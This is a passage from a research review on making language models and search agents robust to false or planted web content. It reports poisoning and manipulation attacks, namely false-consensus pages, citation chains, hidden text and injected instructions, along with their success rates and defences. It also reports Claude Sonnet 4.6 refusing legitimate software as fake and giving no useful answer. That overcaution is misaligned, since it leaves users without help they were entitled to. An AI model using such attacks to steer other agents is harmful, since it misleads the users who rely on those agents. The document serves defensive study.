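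They trained Qwen2.5 7B on ConFiQA, a dataset that pairs questions with accurate and altered passages. Half the training passages were false in the main experiment, and other experiments used smaller shares. The table shows accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning. "Ordinary" means reinforcement learning with only the second kind of attempt.

| False passages in training | Training | Accuracy with accurate passages | Accuracy with false passages |
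|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | Ordinary | 73.6% | 14.3% |
| 1% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.0% |
| 25% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| 50% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The method scored 1 to 2.5 points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning when given accurate passages. Developers can adjust this loss. On another set of multi-step questions, doubling the weight of the second kind of attempt raised accuracy with accurate passages from 75.5 to 78.0 per cent, but lowered it with false ones from 37.3 to 32.7 per cent.

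Lin and colleagues take the result with 1 per cent false passages as evidence that the model learned to tell when a passage is unreliable, not just how often passages are false. But the method's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 17 points to 3, so much of the gain seems to depend on false passages being common in training. In a typical search, far fewer than half of the passages are false, judging by how little misinformation Cattan and colleagues found.

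Part of the gain also came from better recall. When given no passages, the trained model correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions in the false-passage test, up from 25.9 per cent before training. It did even better with the false passages, probably because they contain just one wrong step in a chain and the other steps help.

On questions the model could already answer from memory, the method raised accuracy when given false passages from 57.6 per cent under ordinary training to 89.6 per cent. The difference was much smaller on single-step questions, 62.5 against 66.0 per cent.

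In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more direct reward but got a weaker result. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,300 questions whose search results mixed sound evidence with wrong summaries, outdated claims and prompt injections. A correct and complete answer earned +1, and repeating a forbidden phrase or obeying an injected instruction earned −1. When another language model assigned these rewards, the share of fully successful answers rose from 22.5 to 26.5 per cent of 325 test questions. The increase was not statistically significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. Accuracy on clean questions did not fall materially, and the model followed injected instructions about as often as before.

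This test left little room for accuracy to improve. The model gave the right answer 84.9 per cent of the time before training, because it was also given sound evidence. Most failures were correct answers that also contained a forbidden phrase. The scorer searched the model's reasoning for these phrases too. It made exceptions when words such as "false" appeared nearby, but it may still have penalised a model for discussing a claim before rejecting it.

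### Fine-tuning on debates

Reinforcement learning scores only whole answers, but Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of how a model goes wrong on the way to an answer. In TRACE, the method they present in *Parameters vs. Context*, the model being trained debates each question for up to five rounds with a stronger critic, Qwen3-32B, and a third model decides when to stop. The debates are used only to produce training data, so the finished model answers without debating.

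A program turns each debate into records labelled by whether memory, the passages or both supported the right answer. It leaves out questions that neither source could answer. Training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones that came up in the debate. For example, if the model had the right answer in the second round and abandoned it in the fourth, training on that record lowers the probability of the later answer.

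Huang and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often stopped too early, giving "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". They added one term that gives more weight to an answer's last words and another that discourages stopping mid-answer. The table shows averages over the three ConFiQA test sets for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Accuracy with accurate passages | Accuracy with false passages |
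|---|---|---|
| No passages | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Plain RAG | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% |
| TRACE without debates | 86.2% | 39.3% |
| TRACE without the terms for complete answers | 85.0% | 37.8% |

TRACE improved on Knowledgeable-R1 with both kinds of passage, except that with Llama 3.1 8B, Knowledgeable-R1 was slightly ahead on false passages (47.0 to 46.2 per cent). The debates contributed only two to three points, less than the terms for complete answers. The tests count an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so part of the gain comes from finishing the answer rather than choosing the better source.

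TRACE gained most when the passages contradicted each other, scoring 90.6 per cent against 76.3 for Knowledgeable-R1. It was weaker when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, scoring 29.3 per cent against 31.5 with Qwen and 31.2 against 37.1 with Llama on HotpotQA.

### Adapting selected neurons

The methods described so far train the model without identifying which parts of it handle bad passages. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) began by looking for those parts in Llama 3 8B. Using about 400 HotpotQA questions, they measured how much adding a passage changed the activity of each neuron (a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward blocks) and how much that change affected the answer. They selected 100 neurons that mattered for relevant passages, 100 for irrelevant ones and 30 for both.

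Their method, NeuRIT, then trains the model in two stages. The first adjusts only the neurons for irrelevant passages, so that the model stops without answering when a passage is useless. The second updates all three groups, along with the three layers where neurons linked to irrelevant passages are most concentrated. This stage trains on GPT-4.1 mini summaries that keep only the relevant information in the passages.

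Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 60.1 to 66.3 per cent. On Natural Questions, it rose from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent when the passages contained the answer and from 20.4 to 25.8 per cent when they did not. Training with the first stage alone gave slightly lower accuracy than no training (61.2 against 62.1 per cent on five of the sets), because a model that learns to stay silent also ignores useful evidence. The individual neurons served mainly to locate the right layers. Leaving them out of the second stage lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but choosing the layers from randomly picked neurons lowered it by 4.7.

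Lee and colleagues tested irrelevant passages, not planted false ones, so it is unknown whether their training helps against false passages, and it may even hurt. A page that names the wrong football champion is still relevant to the question, and GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to use only the passages. A model that learns from its summaries will probably extract the false claim accurately.

### Training models to follow the document

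Some researchers deliberately train models to answer from the document even when it is false, so that users can check answers against their source and developers can update them by replacing the document. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, point out that ordinary training data undermine this goal, because when a passage is true, a model can often answer correctly from memory and be rewarded without reading it. If the passage is false, the model has to read it to give the expected answer.

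PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote 24 passage-answer pairs for each question in TriviaQA. It then removed pairs if the answer was correct or the passage did not support it. This left 19,327 examples in which the passage supports a false answer. In one, the passage credits Judy Blume with the novel *Lace*, which Shirley Conran wrote, and the model is trained to answer "Judy Blume".

| Training data for T5 with 3 billion parameters | Score on TriviaQA | Average score on six other sets |
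|---|---|---|
| True passages | 85.2 | 62.4 |
| False passages | 81.7 | 65.7 |
| Both | 85.3 | 65.3 |

Models trained on false passages were better at answering questions about documents in other fields, including biomedicine, although they had a quarter as much training data. Mixing in true passages removed the drop in scores on TriviaQA. The average score on the other datasets rose by a relative 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference.

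Later work uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated questions with easily checked answers and rewarded answers that kept to the text. Their models became more faithful to the context on 11 tasks and outperformed GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

These tests measure how well a model reads a document, not whether the model should believe it. For the same false passage, the training of Köksal and colleagues can require the answer "Judy Blume" and that of Hong and colleagues "Shirley Conran". The right answer depends on the task, since a model should follow a company's price list but doubt some pages on the open web. Training on either kind of example teaches the model one level of trust, which it then applies in every setting.

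### A signal that could reconcile the two aims

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed level of trust works everywhere. They score a system by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so that declining to answer counts as zero. If a share *f* of the documents is accurate, the score of any fixed rule is

*f* × (score on accurate documents) + (1 − *f*) × (score on false documents)

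In tests with Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the documents scored between 64 and 72 on accurate documents and between −57 and −74 on false ones. The average score of such a method rises linearly with the share of documents that are accurate. A method with scores of 68 and −65 would average 55 if nine documents in ten were accurate, but −32 if only one in four were. Answering from memory, the model scored about −1 whatever the documents contained. Relying on memory is therefore better when fewer than about half of the documents are accurate, and much worse when nearly all are.

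As the model writes, AdaCAD pushes the answer further toward the retrieved document the more that document changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran found that with false documents, AdaCAD's weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. A large disagreement between the document and the model therefore shows that they conflict, but not which is right. On 267 questions that the model knew, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7 per cent of the time when the document was false, compared with 19.9 per cent for plain RAG.

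By Bayes' rule, the system needs two other things: how often documents are right in this setting, and evidence of how well the model knows this particular fact. Pham Van and Tran built a system that uses both:

1. The model states what it knows about the question six times. Facts it really knows tend to recur, while guesses vary.
2. A small trained network turns this consistency and other features into a confidence for each fact.
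3. The model reads the document and these facts and reports both what the document states and what it knows.
4. A second small program, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability. It then adjusts those from the document for the reliability that the user has stated, and answers only if the best candidate exceeds 0.5.

A quarter of the documents in the selector's training data were accurate. Suppose it gives a document's answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2:3. If the user states that three quarters of the documents are accurate, the odds that any given document is right rise from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of nine. The answer's odds become 6:1, or a probability of 0.86, and the system now gives that answer. The same model can therefore give more weight to a price list than to the open web without further training.

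On the researchers' own benchmark, which uses Wikidata facts as the documents, the system scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. It matched or beat the best method at every mixture of accurate and false documents tested, apart from small differences that were not significant. But the user has to know how reliable the documents are, and a single reliability figure for a whole collection is a poor estimate when an attacker has targeted one question.

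### New datasets, fluent falsehoods and missing facts

Most of these gains come from tests that resemble the training data, but some carry over to other datasets. Hong and colleagues' detector was trained on Natural Questions and also helped on TriviaQA. RPO's training questions came only from Natural Questions, and accuracy rose on three other datasets. Pham Van and Tran's system generalised less well. They made their predictions before running it on ClashEval, where 89 per cent of the documents were false. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored −29.1, which was 11 points better than plain RAG but worse than the −9.5 of a method that ignores documents and often declines to answer. The selector was trained on Wikidata facts and was overconfident on ordinary text, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18 per cent of the time.

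A detector trained on passages with swapped names may learn only to recognise incoherent text, so more fluent falsehoods are a harder test. Hong and colleagues found that 27.5 per cent of the passages with swapped names no longer fitted their own context. They therefore retrained the detector on false passages written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on passages written by GPT-4, which had none of these mismatches.

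The detector now improved accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.3 points on Natural Questions, or three to six of the 256 test questions, but by up to 12.2 points on TriviaQA. It still found 63 to 69 per cent of the altered passages, so poor detection does not explain the small gain on Natural Questions. A detector trained on both swapped names and fluent rewrites handled both. Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE used ConFiQA for both training and testing, so their scores on false passages do not measure how well they would handle a different kind of falsehood.

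Methods that fall back on the model's memory cannot help when the model doesn't know the fact. Pham Van and Tran tested their system on questions about housing law, 60 per cent of which the model got wrong. With Qwen, their system scored 2.0 and plain RAG scored 11.4, because the system gave weight to knowledge the model did not have. The system's score rose to 8.8 when they told it that 99 per cent of the documents were accurate.

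A model trained to resist documents may also reject true corrections. On one set of multi-step questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69.1 per cent correctly, compared with 72.2 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On single-step questions it did no worse. The drop is small, but these passages correct mistakes about facts that have mostly stayed the same. None of these studies tests a model on a fact that it learned correctly but that has since changed, as with the football champions, where the model may give an outdated answer consistently and confidently.

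## Experiments with agents that search for themselves

In the experiments described so far, models were given their passages and could not look for others if they doubted one. A search agent can run a second search, open the original record or compare more pages. To test whether agents do this, researchers gave them access to many accurate documents and one or a few false ones. Most of the agents searched no more than usual, and some repeated the false claim after reading the evidence against it.

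### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial internets so that no model could answer from memory. GPT-5 invented laws, companies and events and wrote 15,476 articles about them, spread over 77 websites, some unreliable by design. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without the articles in at least two of four attempts, leaving 587. For up to 100 rounds, an agent could run searches, which returned ten results at a time, and open any article in full. In the second condition, a false article written for the question appeared at the top of the first search, while all the accurate articles stayed in place.

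One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four accurate articles on different sites give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and adds that the lower figure comes from a draft that legislators never adopted. An agent that reads this article first has a reason to dismiss the accurate ones it finds later.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
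|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

GPT-5 made about as many tool calls (searches and article reads) per question with the false article (6.61) as without it (6.45). A person who met two different figures for the same penalty would probably look further. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. But more reading would not have prevented every error, because in some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave $8.7 million. The prompt had instructed both models to be sceptical and to compare sources.

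People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. This shows that the questions have findable answers, and Shah and Ozgur use the result only for that purpose. The sample was 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and people answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. Shah and Ozgur also do not explain the 93 per cent figure, which would be 46.5 of 50 questions. The six models tested are also old, all of them OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

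### A ready-made answer against scattered records

*DRNOISE* tests newer models on questions that can only be answered correctly by combining several documents. One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent has to find the suppliers' codes in one document, the certificate dates in another and the arrival times in others. Each task has two separate sets of records that lead to the same answer, in this case Brindle Components. In the second experimental condition, the researchers added one short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both requirements.

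| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The drop also appeared with a different agent program, MiroFlow, in which GPT-5.4 fell from 70 to 22 per cent.

In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false summary, the searches also returned at least one accurate record. But the model searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Tool use fell here but stayed flat in Synthetic Web. One possible reason is that the false summary is the only document that answers the question outright, so an agent may stop searching once it has read it.

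Two further tests separated searching from reasoning by giving GPT-5.4 all the records directly. It answered all 100 questions correctly without the false summary and 91 with it included. In the comparison run, it had been right without the summary and wrong with it on 68 tasks, giving the summary's answer each time. Since it failed only nine tasks when given the records, it must have solved at least 59 of those 68, so it could usually reject the false summary once it had the evidence.

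In the other test, the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly. With the false summary still present, correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Much of the damage therefore comes from the experiment's design, in which the false answer takes one search to find and the true one takes several. Many true answers on the web are as easy to find as false ones, and for those questions the losses would probably be smaller than the 66 to 88 points in the table.

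### How an agent that reasons perfectly can still be fooled

The *DRNOISE* researchers also show mathematically that good reasoning does not protect an agent that tends to stop early. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and needs *m* more steps to collect the records that refute it. Before each step it stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. Otherwise it takes the step, which always succeeds. Once it has all the records, it always answers correctly. The chance that it gets through all *m* steps is (1 − *s*)^*m*, so

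probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If the refutation takes two steps to reach and the agent stops before each with probability 0.3, it reaches the refutation with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and gives the false answer with probability 0.51. An agent that stops with a probability of only 0.1 but needs five steps gives the false answer 41 per cent of the time. Without the false claim, the same agent has no answer to give early, so it completes all five steps and scores 100 per cent. A larger search budget doesn't change these results, because the agent stops before it runs out of budget.

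Real searches often return nothing useful, which adds to the risk. If each search brings the agent one step closer with probability *p*, then even with unlimited searches its chance of reaching the refutation is

[ (1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) ]^*m*

With *s* = 0.1 and two steps, the probability of the false answer is 0.19 if every search succeeds and 0.33 if half of them do.

These are worst cases, because a real agent that stops early may decline to answer or guess something else. Nobody has measured *s*, *m* or *p* for a real agent, so the formula shows how a capable model can fail but not how much of the measured loss comes from early stopping. Some failures do not fit the formula. In one task, GPT-5.4 searched nine times and found a record of a shipment from Rook Machining that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It still named Rook Machining as the supplier whose shipments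 had all been on time. It had also found the records that identify the correct supplier, and in the run without the false summary it named that supplier after five searches.

### Timing matters more than rank

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust whatever comes first in the results, but they never moved the false article to check. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did vary the position of false documents. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three different models. Such agents run many searches and write a long report. For each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote documents supporting a false conclusion, and the researchers added some of them to the search results. They counted a failure only if the report endorsed the false conclusion.

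No report reached the false conclusions without the false documents. The share that did was 54.7 per cent with one false document, 61.0 per cent with three and 58.3 per cent with five. The position of the false documents in the results made almost no difference, with rates of 66.2 per cent when they were at the front, 65.5 per cent when they were spread out and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back.

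The stage at which the documents arrived mattered much more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when they met the documents before starting their research, 44.2 per cent when they met them midway, and 85.5 per cent when they met them just before writing the report. This fits the stopping argument, since an agent about to write has no steps left to find a refutation. WebThinker was more robust than DeerFlow when the documents came first (27.7 against 53.3 per cent), but not when they came last (87.7 against 83.3 per cent). Its earlier resistance therefore came mostly from later research crowding out the false document, and much less from recognising it as false.

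The type of source had some effect on whether agents accepted false claims. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61.0 per cent of the time when the document looked like a research paper and 37.5 per cent when it looked like a social media post. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 84.0 per cent for the trade review and 54.3 per cent for an anonymous, hedged forum post with the same claim. Discounting a forum post is reasonable, but a dishonest author can easily make a document look like a paper. Conditional deference was no higher for an official-looking audit report, at 82.7 per cent, than for the trade review, so the false claim did not need a prestigious source to mislead the model.

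### Manipulated recommendations

Most of the deliberately false pages an agent finds will probably be written to sell something. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request they invented a product or service and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting it. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the invented product or service. No agent did so in the 572 runs without manipulated pages.

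Some attacks hid text in a page where a human reader would not see it, or put the promotion only in the short summary that a search engine displays. These rarely worked, with average success rates between 0.3 and 2.4 per cent. The others imitated the signs of good evidence, using a single page with apparent institutional authority, several seemingly unrelated pages that agreed, or pages that cited one another.

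| Model | All attacks | False authority | False consensus | False citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
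| Average of 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to false information hidden in web pages than to prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time when the hidden text gave the model an instruction, and 18.2 per cent of the time when text hidden in the same places looked like evidence.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of manipulated pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The false-consensus attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 with two and 77 with three. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did rank. Giving more weight to a claim that more pages support is sensible when the pages are independent, but the model treated different-looking pages as independent when one author had written them all. Zhou, Huang and colleagues name this problem in *Evidence Laundering*,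 a 2026 conference paper on how deep research agents mistake correlated sources for independent evidence.

Exact copies did not affect Gemini, but repetition can affect other agents. In the tests of *EchoSpec* (2026), small search agents adopted a false claim more often as the number of paraphrases of it increased.

The success rates leave out partial effects. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal compared with the same model's answer to unmanipulated results. Of the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15.0 per cent still moved the answer substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product, but its answers shifted substantially in 8 of its 264 attacked cases.

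A model can also score zero by refusing too much. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked models for advice on adding a "skill", an add-on that lets an AI agent do something new, to OpenClaw, a real agent program. When the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten scenarios and gave no useful answer in any, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sound answer in all ten. When three manipulated pages recommended an invented skill, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the command to install it.

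Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the scenarios so that the add-on only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw as illegitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three quarters of the cases. Claude did not reject a similar program, Hermes Agent, in three clean trials, so unfamiliarity with new software may not be the whole reason. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate how often Claude rejects legitimate products, but they show that a model with a perfect score against attacks can still fail users by rejecting such products.

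### What the freedom to search adds

Unlike these experiments, *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can search with a model that receives the same results passively. It added one unreliable page to five real Google results and tested 17 models on 300 cases. Sixty cases involved misinformation, and the rest involved advertising, bias, harmful advice and prompt injection. In the simplest set-up, software searched for the user's exact question and gave the model the results. In another, the model decided what to search for, up to three times. A third used a research program that splits up the question, searches, reviews what it has found and searches again. The table gives the success rates for misinformation.

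| Model | Results supplied | Model searches for itself | Research program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9% | 81.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 8.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 10.6% | not tested |

Being able to search helped GPT-5 a great deal but barely helped GPT-4.1-mini. Across all five risks, attacks on models that searched for themselves succeeded 5.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 77.8 per cent against GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the benefit for the weaker models came from the research program, which requires the model to review its evidence.

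Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the unreliable page had misled Qwen3-8B, which raises these rates for that model and probably for similar ones. A model that decides whether to search may also answer without searching and never see the bad page, so part of the improvement in the middle column might not come from better checking.

GPT-5's results here look much better than in Synthetic Web, where one false article lowered its score by 47 points. The tasks differ in how much work it takes to check a claim. Dong and colleagues put the unreliable page in the same short list as several real ones, so a model could often compare them without another search. In many of their cases, *m* in the stopping formula is therefore close to zero. In Synthetic Web no single article contains the complete answer, and in *DRNOISE* the refutation may be several searches away.

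The researchers also looked at ordinary search results, with nothing added. Of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical user queries, 4.3 per cent came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. When Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 health questions with and without search, its answer changed between yes and no on 46 of them, often towards accepting an unproven treatment. The researchers deliberately chose questions with no settled answer, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower.

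### Telling the agent to check

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to verify what it reads. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to check the answer against the evidence and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false summary from 12 to 28 per cent. Two more specific instructions, which warned about summaries and told the model to prefer underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64 per cent. *DRNOISE* does not present these as a general defence, because they describe the trick that the test uses. An operator who does not know the trick in advance could write only the general instruction.

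Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites had little effect. Filtering the search results with GPT-4.1-mini before the agent read them cut successful attacks by about half, though the filter caught only 44.2 per cent of the bad pages. Chen and colleagues tried a longer prompt that ranked kinds of evidence and asked for two or three independent sources, though such a request can't do much against pages that only look independent. The prompt lowered the attack success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7.

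Zhu and colleagues compared a warning before the research with a check afterwards, in which a second agent verified the finished report claim by claim. Without either measure, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 per cent of reports, depending on the model. With both, it did so in 15 to 62 per cent. The weakest model did slightly worse with both measures than with either alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same contaminated results and could find the false documents again.

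Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-equipped models, including the three that ran the agents, had all classified as misleading when asked about them directly. Those three models still endorsed the documents' claims in their reports. Dong and colleagues observed the same gap with GPT-4.1-mini, which could often recognise an unreliable page when that was its task but followed such pages while answering a question. Models seem to check sources when asked to, but neglect to do so when checking is only a step in another task.

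More checking may not help if a false page has already determined what the agent checks. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pages that introduce a made-up criterion for comparing products. The agents adopted the criterion and researched it, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. Telling the agents to verify their evidence made this less common but also made the reports noticeably less useful.

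### Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 99 per cent and at zero

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time in Jeripity Venkata's experiment with one contradicting sentence, but recommended none of the invented products in Chen and colleagues' experiment. These results can both be right because the tests have little in common besides the model.

| | One contradicting sentence | Manipulated recommendations |
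|---|---|---|
| User's request | a fact, often about an obscure film or person | advice on a product or service |
| What the model saw | one false sentence | ten search results, one to three of them manipulated |
| Accurate alternatives | only its memory, correct 52 per cent of the time | at least seven genuine results, plus its memory |
| What counted as failure | giving the sentence's answer | recommending the invented product |
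| Failures | 99.1% | 0 of 264 |

The most important difference is probably that the agent's search also returns genuine results. Chen and colleagues report that Claude often flagged the manipulated pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others, which is impossible when the model is given only a single sentence. The user's apparent intention also differs, since a lone sentence may look like a premise to accept, while a request for advice about a password manager does not.

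Some wrong answers are also easier to avoid than others. A false director of a real film is as plausible as the true one to a model that doesn't know the film. The promoted products were unknown brands, so a model can avoid recommending them by preferring names it already knows, without judging any evidence. Claude's rejections of OpenClaw are what one would expect if it partly relies on this preference.

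The kind of task had the same effect on other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the false summary in 98.1 per cent of the *DRNOISE* tasks it could otherwise solve but endorsed only 20.1 per cent of the manipulated recommendations. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures were 72.6 and 25.8 per cent. Gemini was therefore more resistant than DeepSeek on the first task but less resistant on the second, so a ranking of models by resistance to false pages may not hold across different kinds of task.

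Chen and colleagues did not test the models without search, so their results do not show that searching protected Claude. The number of searches does not explain the results. Claude searched 2.31 times per request on average, and Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, searched 2.69 times. GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.36 times and was nearly as resistant as Claude, apparently because it relied more on knowledge from its training.

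The results also do not show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject a false fact found during a search, and no other experiment in this section tested this. The closest evidence is for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dong and colleagues' misinformation pages misled that model in 10.6 per cent of cases when it searched for itself. A fair comparison would give Claude each false claim, whether about a fact or a product, once alone and once among genuine search results.

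The result of zero failures is also less precise than it looks, because the 264 attacks are six variations on the same 44 requests. If only the requests count as independent, seeing no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

These experiments tested models inside programs that the researchers assembled. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for research agents and found none that tested a commercial product from the planted page through to the finished report. Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research, but they had to supply the false documents as the user's own files, which a model has more reason to trust than web pages. When given three false documents from apparently authoritative sources, it adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports.

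## Training search agents to look past repeated false claims

In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 often answered before it had found the records, and a general instruction to keep searching helped only a little. Another approach is to change how an agent learns when to stop searching. Many agents with downloadable weights learn this through reinforcement learning on question answering, where the usual reward does little to encourage checking a page that already states an answer.

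### How a model learns to search

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia:

1. The model reads a question and reasons in writing. If it needs a fact, it writes a search query between two markers.
2. A program detects the markers, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the three best-matching passages to the model's text.
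3. The model reasons further, then searches again or writes its answer.
4. A second program compares the answer with the reference. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
5. Training makes the words the model wrote in successful attempts more likely.

Step 5 skips the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included them, the 7B model's average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent. Ordinary RAG scored 30.4 per cent. The prompt included instructions on how to search but not when, and the model learned to search more often during training.

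Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine with a second language model that writes the search results. This is cheaper, at about $71 of computing against $587 for the same 64,000 Google searches. It also lets the trainer control quality, because one word in the prompt makes the second model write "useful" or "noisy" documents. Training starts with mostly useful documents and becomes noisier. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy results is

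*p* = *p*(start) + (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / 3 × (*p*(end) − *p*(start))

For the 7B model, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75 over training and is 0.25 at the halfway point. A 3B model trained with this schedule reached 34.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 32.6 per cent when half the results were noisy throughout training. On real Google results, the 7B model scored 40.9 per cent and Search-R1 scored 39.5 per cent.

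In this training, a noisy document is one that lacks the answer. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the noisy results discussed prize money and old time gaps, and none named the wrong rider as runner-up. The agent can therefore learn to search again when the results are useless, but it gets little practice with pages that confidently state a wrong answer.

### What the final-answer reward leaves out

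In a clean collection such as Wikipedia, a passage that states an answer is usually right. An agent that answers from the first such passage therefore usually earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that checks, so training does not favour checking. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) identifies a related weakness: a reward for the outcome alone also reinforces attempts that reached the right answer through a shortcut or an invented step. *SearchGym* (2026) trains agents on invented facts so that they have to search instead of answering from memory. This makes an agent rely on what it finds, but does not by itself teach it to doubt a page.

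The same reward encourages guessing. A wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than refusing.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models before and after reinforcement finetuning on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. They then used o3-mini to make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition the solution needs, and rewarded the model for answering these with "I don't know". With a tenth of the training problems altered, the refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85 per cent. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points.

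The training also raised refusals of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 9 to 99 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the test were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would have scored just as well. The method's effect also depends on the model, since a 1.5B model trained on the same one-in-ten mixture still refused only 4 per cent of the unanswerable word problems.

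### Eight copies of one false claim

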